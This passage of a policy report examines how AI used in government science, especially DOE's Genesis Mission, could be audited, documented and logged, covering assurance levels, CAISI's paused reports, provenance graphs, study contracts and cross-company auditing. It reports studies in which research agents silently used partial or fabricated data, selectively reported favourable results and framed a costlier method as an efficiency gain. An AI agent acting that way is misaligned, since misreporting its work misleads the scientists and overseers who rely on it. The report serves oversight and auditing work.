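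Data leakage shows why this matters. Imagine that an agent predicts the melting points of 500 published compounds and gets 95% of them nearly right. The company behind its reasoning model probably trained it on many scientific papers, which may have included the 500 melting points. The laboratory can't check the training data. It can test the agent on compounds that nobody has measured, but someone has to make and melt them first. If that costs $2,000 per compound, a test on 100 compounds costs $200,000, and the laboratory may have to pay again when the company replaces the model.

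The committee recommended that DOE lead the development of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for foundation models, including tests of whether their outputs obey physical laws. It also wanted DOE to set and enforce standard protocols for training, documenting and reproducing models across its laboratories, and to keep investing in traditional simulation. The Genesis benchmarks and cards partly address the first two recommendations, but they do much less for the companies' models. A DOE protocol for documenting training data is of little use if DOE does not have the data, so DOE would have to get that information through its contracts.

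### How cleared reviewers check weapons models

Some Genesis work will stay secret whatever DOE's contracts contain. One of the programme's users is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Federal law restricts information about the design of these weapons to people who have a clearance and need the information for their work. A model can sometimes reproduce its training data, so the weights of a model trained on weapons designs may be as sensitive as the designs, and a reviewer would need a clearance even to send the model questions.

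The weapons laboratories have long experience of reviewing models in secret. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and since then the laboratories have judged the weapons mainly through simulations, experiments on components and data from old tests. They often summarise the result as a ratio:

confidence ratio = margin / uncertainty

The margin is the gap between what a component is expected to deliver and the least it must deliver. Suppose a component must deliver 10 units of energy, and the simulation predicts 14, give or take 2. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is (14 − 10)/2, or 2. If the laboratory replaces a slow part of the simulation with a neural network that adds an independent error of 1.5, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5, and the ratio falls to 1.6. A reviewer who thinks the network's error is really 4 would get a ratio of about 0.9, so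 the margin would no longer cover the uncertainty. Most of a reviewer's work is challenging the uncertainty estimate, because the people who built the model may have underestimated it.

Several groups with clearances do this. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which both design nuclear weapons, review each other's work. Federal law requires the laboratory directors to assess the weapons every year, with the help of "red teams" of experts who challenge the findings. The results go to the president and Congress. The government also consults JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances.

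In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons would last. It agreed that most types should last at least 100 years, and the government released an unclassified summary. The public learned the conclusion and roughly how the laboratories had reached it, but could not check the data, so anyone who accepted the conclusion had to trust JASON's competence and its independence from the laboratories. This is about as much as the public can expect from a review of secret work, but considerably more than a statement by the laboratories alone would have offered.

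### Auditors who see confidential material

A similar arrangement might work for models that are secret for commercial reasons. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine the leading AI companies using non-public information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do for company accounts. The paper defines a frontier model as a general-purpose one no more than a year behind the best. That would include the models that Genesis agents are built on, but probably not a DOE model that only predicts the properties of alloys.

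The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Unintended behaviour includes unreliable performance, so an auditor could reasonably check a company's claims about how well its model does chemistry, even though scientific accuracy is not a separate category. The auditors would also examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and makes decisions about safety.

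Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
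| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The melting-point test shows how the levels might differ. At AAL-1, an auditor could run the test and record the company's assurance that the answers were not in the training data. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the engineers and inspect records of the training data. Neither audit would rule out that the company had prepared a special set of records for the auditor. Only an AAL-4 audit would, and nobody can yet carry one out. A government office that reads "independently audited" in a sales brochure should therefore first ask for the level of the audit.

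Auditors would get more access at higher levels. The paper's list includes the model's internals, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The paper also suggests using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. That seems a risky basis for an audit. A summary can leave out the one fact that matters, as with Elsa, and the auditor would not be allowed to check it against the original.

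Brundage and colleagues are right that audits should expire. They want "living assessments, not stale PDFs", in which every finding lists its assumptions and lapses when one of them stops being true. An audit of Elsa from January 2026 would have lapsed in March, when Google's Gemini replaced Anthropic's Claude. An audit of a Genesis agent would at least need to be checked again whenever the company changed the underlying model. The paper recommends automated monitoring for things that change quickly and full reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company is run.

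### Who pays and who is qualified

A company that chooses and pays its auditor gives that auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to oversee accounting firms.

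Most of these rules still let audited companies pay their auditors, although the paper calls for urgent work on alternatives. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, suggests that changing this arrangement could help a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that researchers gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor, paid these auditors from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment. Repeating an audit of an AI company is also much harder than measuring a chimney twice.

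A further problem with Genesis is that DOE is both the customer and a developer. If DOE paid the auditors, it would be paying people to criticise its own programme. Congress could fund the auditors separately, or assign the audits to the Government Accountability Office.

Finding the auditors may be even harder. An auditor of a fusion model needs to understand neural networks and plasma physics, and weapons work also requires a clearance. Many of the people who meet all three conditions work for the laboratories or used to, so each added requirement makes it harder to find someone independent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise. This should work reasonably well for unclassified science, where DOE could pair a firm that tests AI with physicists from a university that has no Genesis money. For weapons work,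 JASON is a better model, because most of its members have jobs elsewhere.

The field is so small that several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for companies that insure or certify products. Many of these organisations would gain from a rule requiring audits. The proposal may still be right, but a legislator should get a second opinion on the cost.

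### The government's own AI testers

Confidential audits also depend on what the auditors may tell the public. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a summary or a redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. A recent dispute in the US government shows how easily the public version can disappear.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests companies' models, often before release, under voluntary agreements. On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which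 summarises the *Journal*'s article, says the pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, and that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

The order, which Trump had signed on June 2, made some of this work secret. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), it directs the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again as far as possible, arguing that open findings help the whole field. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had been blocked from publishing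 and why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

Later reports broadly support the *Journal*'s account, but some overstate it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, states that the center "has stopped publishing its research". In fact, it published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on July 17 and Kimi K3 on July 23. The news list on NIST's website also includes a piece on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. The list does not appear to include any recent assessment of an American model. So the center kept publishing about Chinese models, which it can test without an American company's cooperation, but apparently stopped publishing about the models American agencies are most likely to use.

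The Kimi K3 report is a good example of what readers lose. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart gave the model 41 known flaws in web browser software and asked it to write attacks that exploited them. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable models managed it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The report also lists weaknesses in the test, such as having no one defend the network.

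With figures like these, readers can calculate how high the true success rate might be. By the method used above for hurricanes, no successes in 41 independent tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 45%, which is not very reassuring. Readers could not have done either calculation if the center had announced only that it found Kimi K3 less dangerous than American models.

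There are legitimate reasons for secrecy. According to Gizmodo, the *Journal* linked the instruction to worries that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Attackers might learn from a detailed report which model to use and for what. But the Kimi K3 report gives scores without explaining how to carry out an attack. Similar reports on American models should be possible, perhaps after a delay. Results on scientific accuracy should be even easier to publish, because a table of a model's errors in predicting melting points would rarely help an attacker.

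Outsiders also have little access to the rules for the tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Despite the agreement, the administration declined to hand over key documents in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the test a company passed was demanding.

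### Independence from the White House

The center's independence has weakened too. Its director left within days of taking the job in April, and the next one resigned in July. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. The administration has also renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

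Some people think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. It gets only $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The 12 Genesis awards from October are worth almost 16 times the center's annual funding. But the White House, which would oversee the testers, also promotes the American AI industry and launched the Genesis Mission. Brundage and colleagues propose rules that require auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and an auditor in this position would not qualify.

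In any case, the center would have met only part of Genesis's need for outside auditing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's task as unclassified testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center coordinates with DOE on evaluations, but its stated mandate does not include checking whether a model's physics is right. A laboratory could still use the center's reports to learn about the commercial model inside an agent, including how well the model's safeguards work.

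### Bills in Congress and DOE's contracts

The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are the three major proposals in Congress for testing frontier models. None had become law by December 4, 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Because these bills target dangerous models, they might lead to more tests of the commercial models behind Genesis agents but would probably do little to check a specialised model of alloys or plasma.

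DOE could do some of this without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into government purchasing, especially for risky uses. DOE is negotiating with AI companies that want to work with its 17 laboratories, and it could require each company to accept an outside auditor, give notice of updates, and say, when asked, whether particular test data were in its training data. The contract should also settle what the auditor may publish and how long the company or DOE may delay publication. CAISI had no such protection, so its reports on American models could stop as soon as officials told it to pause.

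## Documentation and logs for research done by AI agents

The "cards" that the Department of Energy plans for its Genesis Mission models follow the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, how well it performs and when people should not use it. Gebru and others also designed the datasheet, which records who collected a dataset, how they did it and what they left out.

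*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from models and data to whole studies. It is a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning. Nineteen researchers from fields including computer science, social science and biomedicine agreed on it, among them Kapoor and Narayanan, who had surveyed data leakage across 17 fields. Scientists can use the checklist to plan a study, referees to review one, and journals to set a standard.

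### How completely developers fill in model cards

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for 67% of about two million models, and the median card was 238 words long. Cards are more common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had one in January 2026, though the quality varied widely.

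Model cards are weakest on the subjects an auditor would care about. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 of them and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and performance measures, about 60% named uses outside its scope, and fewer than 20% covered interpretability. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) converted public model pages into standard lists of components and found that the pages supplied, on average, only 19.5% of the model-card information such a list should contain. Of the 18 popular cards that *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined, 17 contained sample code, but only 12 discussed intended uses, limitations or risks. Developers seem to write cards mainly to help other people run the model.

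### When an agent makes the choices

Even a complete model card describes only the model, and a REFORMS checklist describes a study as its authors understand it. If an agent chose the data, wrote the code and drafted the paper, its human authors may not know some of the choices that produced the result.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out entire machine-learning studies. They invented a puzzle about strings of coloured shapes so that neither system could have seen it in training. In one experiment, they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. With 30% of the answers wrong, even a perfect method should score only about 70%.

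One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored 71%. The researchers read the run's code and found that the agent had used only part of the data. In another run, the agent had made up a dataset to save time. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned this. The AI Scientist v2 also reduced or replaced the data in several runs, and its papers did not always disclose it.

The agents also chose their tests badly. Given 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory picked from the first four 82% of the time, whatever order they were listed in. When The AI Scientist v2 was given the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it was not. Both systems favoured experiments with high test scores when choosing which results to report. If an agent tries many methods and reports the one that did best on the test, the score will partly reflect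 luck.

Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when it read only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The researchers therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code. Newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes, but readers would need the logs to check.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with code but only 38% with execution traces or random seeds, the starting numbers needed to repeat a run. Ordinary machine-learning projects have a similar gap. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 projects that had shown some concern for matters such as fairness and privacy, and found that developers did not normally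 log measures of fairness or privacy.

### One decision in a provenance graph

PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), uses a graph to record which data led to which result, information that a chronological list of events does not show. *PROV-DM* distinguishes entities, such as a dataset or a decision; activities, such as a simulation; and agents, which bear responsibility for the entities and activities. An agent in PROV can be a person, an organisation or any kind of software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

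*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover AI agents. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings for the next, and a program scores the options. An AI agent then prompts GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose one.

If layer 212 of a metal part came out badly, an engineer could work backwards from the settings.

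| Record | Type | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for layer 212 | Entity | Output of the agent's comparison of the options |
| Comparison of the options | Activity | Used the scores and predictions; drew on a call to GPT-4o |
| Analysis agent | Agent | Responsible for the comparison and the decision |
| Call to GPT-4o | Activity | Used a prompt and produced a response |
| Prompt and response | Entities | The exact text that went in and came out |
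| Scores | Entity | Output of the scoring program, based on the predictions |
| Predictions | Entity | Output of the physics model, based on sensor readings |
| Sensor readings from layer 211 | Entity | Output of the program that runs the sensors |

If the scores favoured one option and GPT-4o recommended another, the engineer should look at the prompt and response first. If a sensor reading was wrong, GPT-4o's recommendation may have been reasonable given the bad data. The engineer could also follow the graph forwards to see which later layers the decision affected, since each decision feeds into the next and a print can have thousands of layers.

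Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and their first version handled only language models. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that the record should cover any model that steers an experiment, and should include the model's uncertainty estimate and the rule that turned its output into an action. For example, if a neural network stops a printer whenever it predicts overheating, an auditor needs to know the temperature limit as well as the prediction.

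### Provenance coverage and soundness

A graph of this kind shows how the agent chose the settings, but not whether the evidence supports each sentence of a report about the finished part. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a research agent that was asked to make neural network training more efficient. Its method used 23% more computing and took 18% longer, but it improved accuracy, which the agent's paper presented as a gain in efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but independent evaluators still spent hours working out how the agent had reached its conclusion.

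Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that connects sources to steps of reasoning and those steps to claims. They define two main measures:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to their sources / all claims

provenance soundness = citations that support their claim / all citations

A citation here means one pair of a claim c and a source s. Each pair gets a score v(c, s) between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim, and the pair counts as sound if the score exceeds a threshold τ that suits the field. In symbols, with P as the set of all pairs:

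soundness = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[v(c, s) > τ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false.

If a report makes 20 claims and a reader can trace 16 of them to a source, coverage is 16/20, or 80%. If each of those 16 claims cites one source, and the sources support 12 of the claims, soundness is 12/16, or 75%. Twelve of the 20 claims (60%) pass both checks, which equals coverage times soundness (0.80 × 0.75).

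The multiplication works only because each traceable claim has one citation. If the 12 good claims had three supporting citations each and the four bad ones had one each, soundness would rise to 36/40, or 90%. Multiplying would then give 72%, although still only 60% of the claims would pass both checks. An agent could therefore raise its soundness score by adding citations to claims already well supported. An auditor should instead ask for the share of claims that pass both checks.

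Rasheed and colleagues add measures of how many conflicts between sources the report discloses and how many minutes an expert needs to check a claim. The first covers only the sources the agent retrieved, so a report could get a perfect score on it even if the agent never found the one study linking a solvent to liver damage.

The proposal is an argument with a small worked example, and nobody has yet shown how well the measures work on a large set of reports. Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that coverage alone is not enough, because a citation can lead to a real paper that does not support the claim. They expect automated checks to take milliseconds per claim, but a check would be wrong if the program misjudged what a technical passage implies.

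### Records organised around claims

In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory (2026) propose a format for recording what such measures require. Most logging tools for AI agents store a sequence of calls to models and other software. The proposed format would give every important product of the research, including each dataset, draft, figure and claim, its own identity and history.

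In their example, a draft paper claims that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the results show a smaller gain or none. The record would build up as follows.

1. The experiment's results get an identifier and a digital fingerprint.
2. So does the draft paper.
3. A program extracts the claim from the draft.
4. The claim gets its own record, which points to the relevant row and value in the results.
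5. A checking program compares the claim with that value.
6. It adds a verdict of "unsupported" to the claim's record, with both numbers.

A reviewer could then search for unsupported claims without reading hundreds of calls. If somebody later corrects a claim, the correction becomes a new entry and the old one remains. The format also records human interventions and anything the agent rejected, which would preserve negative results.

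A record of a claim does not guarantee that the claim is true, and Yin and colleagues accept that checking programs may be incomplete. They also doubt that laboratories can adopt the whole format soon, so they suggest five minimum requirements. Systems should identify each product, record how one product led to another, attach every test score to the item tested, connect claims to evidence, and record human decisions and rejections. A laboratory that already uses PROV could convert these records to PROV format.

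### Study contracts and missing evidence

Even a full record of an agent's work can't show what the agent was supposed to do. For example, an agent might test a drug model on data from three hospitals and log every step correctly, but the log wouldn't show that its supervisor had asked for five. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes a "study contract" that fixes the plan before the work starts. Scientists do something similar when they register drug trials in advance.

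The contract states the research question, the permitted scope of the conclusions, the data, the methods to compare, the measures of success, the planned runs and the evidence required. It also records who approved the study and how the agent may adapt the plan, such as when it may stop a run early. The agent can propose changes, but only a person can approve them. A digital fingerprint of the approved version reveals any later edit.

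The list of planned runs guards against selective reporting. Suppose the contract calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed. If a new method beats the old one in 15 of those 20, it wins 75% of the time. But if the other four crashed because the method was unstable, 15 out of 24, or 62.5%, may be the fairer figure. Waks and Glocker want the contract to include a rule for missing runs and want all 24 runs accounted for, though they do not insist on dividing by 24.

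They also explain why some faults cannot be found in the finished work. Suppose two studies produce identical files, and neither tested at a second hospital. The first study's contract required that test, while the second's made it optional. Any reviewer who sees only the files, however skilled, has to give both studies the same verdict, although the first broke its contract.

Waks and Glocker tested this with eight pairs of study packages, one sound and one faulty in each pair. Eighteen language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed each package without its contract. The models reported a defect in 104 of the 144 reviews of faulty packages, declined to decide in 32 and gave no usable answer in eight. Six of the faults left a contradiction in the package, such as unequal computing budgets for the methods being compared, and 16 to 18 models noticed each one. The other two faults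 were omissions. Two models noticed a missing description of how the data had been divided, and one noticed a missing results file.

A simple program with access to the contracts caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Waks and Glocker point out that the comparison was unfair because the program also had a rule written for each fault. They created the packages themselves, and eight pairs are too few to estimate how often reviewers would miss such faults in practice. They have built only part of the system for letting agents adapt their plans. They also warn that an agent rewarded for keeping its contracts might propose trivial studies that are easy to complete.

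A contract would have helped in the AIM-NASH case, because the European Medicines Agency could have checked when PathAI set its pass marks.

### CrossAudit and reviewers from another company

Somebody still has to check the agent's work against the rules, and an agent may produce more work than people can read. Developers often give this job to another copy of the same model, but models tend to rate their own writing more highly. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) proposes having a model from a different company review each step.

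1. The research agent saves a batch of work to its own repository, a store of files that records every change.
2. Ordinary scripts check for definite faults, such as missing units or a calculation that did not converge. No model can overrule them.
3. The auditing model reads the work and a rulebook written by a person. It can block the work only by citing a rule.
4. The agent revises the work, normally for up to three rounds. If the two still disagree, a person decides.

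The auditor keeps its reports in a second repository. Neither model can write to the other's.

Dong has used a version of this in a chemistry project, with an agent based on Anthropic's Claude and an auditor from OpenAI. Over 21 cycles, the auditor reported 23 distinct problems, and later audits confirmed that the agent had fixed 20 of them. A typical audit took six minutes. The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the problems would have been found anyway. Nobody recorded how much time people spent on the repairs.

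Dong and Chen also ran a trial on 30 artificial batches of results. They planted 43 faults in 20 of them and left the other 10 clean.

| Checker | Faults found | Expected by chance | Clean batches blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 17 | 4.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude auditor | 38 | 22.4 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 auditor | 41 | 31.8 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.1 found the most faults but blocked every batch, so its verdicts could not separate sound batches from faulty ones. The raw count of faults is also misleading because, as the chance figures show, an auditor that flags almost everything will name many real faults by luck. Part of the disagreement came from a rule that "each numeric entry" needs a unit and a source. GPT-5.1 applied the rule literally, even to technical settings that nobody had meant to require a source for, while Claude did not.

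The trial can't show whether a reviewer from another company is better, because a script produced the work and so neither model was judging its own work. The trial also wasn't blind, because the list of planted faults had been public from the start. An audit of the project's own files found this, and Dong and Chen accepted the finding and corrected their claims.

The CrossAudit paper acknowledges that a dishonest laboratory could rerun an audit until the work passed, rewrite the history before publishing it, or misreport which company's model did the review. Models from different companies probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. The public version of CrossAudit saves the auditor's reports but not the full exchanges with the model.

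### Experiments and data that never reach the log

A laboratory could also run an agent on an unrecorded computer until it got a good result, then repeat the successful version with logging switched on. The official log would show only the repeated run. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking successful in one run, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A contract would not prevent this if the laboratory wrote it after the secret runs. Testing the method on data the laboratory had never seen would be a better safeguard.

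Even an accurate log will miss any filtering of the data that happened before the log began. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, give an example from drug safety. For decades, chemists have dropped molecules that looked dangerous before anyone tested them fully, so models that predict safety learn mostly from the molecules chemists kept. AI systems that design new drugs can now propose the kinds of molecules that chemists used to reject, and the safety models have little data on them. The models' test scores may not reveal this weakness, because the test data have the same gap.

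Statisticians can sometimes correct for such a gap. If chemists fully tested one in ten molecules of a suspicious type, statisticians can count each result ten times. This correction is impossible if the chemists tested none of them, because there are no results to count.

Records of the rejected molecules would at least show the size of the problem. In Dunn and Beltran's hypothetical example, 8% of the molecules that chemists once proposed belonged to a suspicious group, but only 1% of the fully tested ones did. Now 15% of the molecules that an AI system proposes belong to it. Someone with only the test data would see a fifteenfold increase, although the share among proposed molecules has not quite doubled. The safety model's training data also contains far fewer of these molecules than the chemists' proposals would suggest.

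Dunn and Beltran call the missing information "exclusion provenance". They want companies to record how many candidates they dropped at each stage, why, and which version of the rule they applied. The record should distinguish candidates dropped over safety concerns from those dropped because of failed synthesis or lack of money. It should also distinguish tests that nobody ran from results that a company kept private, and show whether an old rule protected patients in a way that nothing has replaced.

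They caution that a rejected molecule was not necessarily toxic, since some old rules were too strict. Many reasons for rejection are secret or were never written down. They have designed a test of whether such records improve decisions but have not run it, and they would narrow or drop the requirement if the test showed no benefit. EPA's screening software is a simpler case because the rejected papers still exist, so the agency would only have to keep the list of them.

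Finally, a log can be accurate even when the method is bad. For example, an agent may correctly log every step while training and testing a model on images from the same patients. A reviewer can discover this leakage from the log, but only by thinking to compare the patients in the training and test sets. CrossAudit has the same limit, as Dong and Chen say. It cannot detect a badly calibrated instrument or an honest description of the wrong data.

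### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storing a log usually costs much less than paying someone to read it. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check a claim, checking a report with 20 claims takes five hours. A funder that received 1,000 such reports a year and checked one in ten would need 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time, which a large agency can afford. Checking every report would take five people working full time for about half a year.

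Scripts should do as much of the checking as possible. While preparing a later study, Dong and Chen asked a model to convert units and then compare two numbers. It chose the right conversion factor but multiplied incorrectly, with errors up to 20 times as large as the difference it was judging. A four-line script got the answer right every time.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit access. If an agent reads medical records, its prompts may contain patients' details, and a complete log will copy them. The format that Yin and colleagues propose can refer to a file by its location and fingerprint instead of including its contents. The public could see that a dataset existed and had not changed, and an authorised reviewer could open it. This protects small or predictable records less well, because an outsider could guess the contents and confirm the guess with the fingerprint.

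Trade secrets require a similar division. Dunn and Beltran suggest confidential reviews, secure computers, summary statistics and blind tests, rather than asking companies to publish the structures of rejected molecules. Other researchers have proposed similar methods for auditing AI companies. CrossAudit creates a new risk because it sends unpublished and possibly patentable work to a second AI company. A laboratory with sensitive data would need a contract with that company or an auditing model it could run itself.

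Secrecy should not cover everything, though. A company may have good reason to hide a molecule's structure, but disclosing the number of failed runs seldom gives away anything valuable. Even when the data stay private, the public could see the plan, the number of runs, the model versions and the broad reasons for any exclusions.

### What a funder could require

A public funder can ask for these records before it pays, when researchers have the most reason to agree. Dong and Chen suggest that funders require a public record of how a laboratory supervised its agents. Funders could reasonably require more than that.

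| Condition | What it would help to reveal |
|---|---|
| Register the question, data, measures and planned runs before the work starts | Goals that changed after the results came in |
| Record the runs with software that the agent cannot alter | Missing or edited entries |
| Report failed runs and excluded data, with reasons | Results based only on successes |
| Connect each main claim to its evidence | Claims that the evidence does not support |
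| Deposit the code, random seeds, model versions and logs with an independent archive | Results that nobody can repeat |

The funder, not the researchers, should choose which claims to check, and only after the report arrives, so that researchers can't prepare a few good examples. If the grant pays for computing, the funder could compare the bill with the log. A laboratory that paid for 900 hours and logged 300 would have to explain the other 600. This comparison would not catch experiments run on a computer that somebody else paid for.

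The conditions should depend on what the research is for. A student who uses an agent to tidy a spreadsheet shouldn't have to register a contract. Scientists exploring a new idea need freedom to change direction, provided they label the results as exploratory. The full set of conditions makes more sense for research that might support a drug approval or a limit on a chemical. An agency that later relied on such a study could add the study's records to the Model and System Dossier that Caputo proposes.
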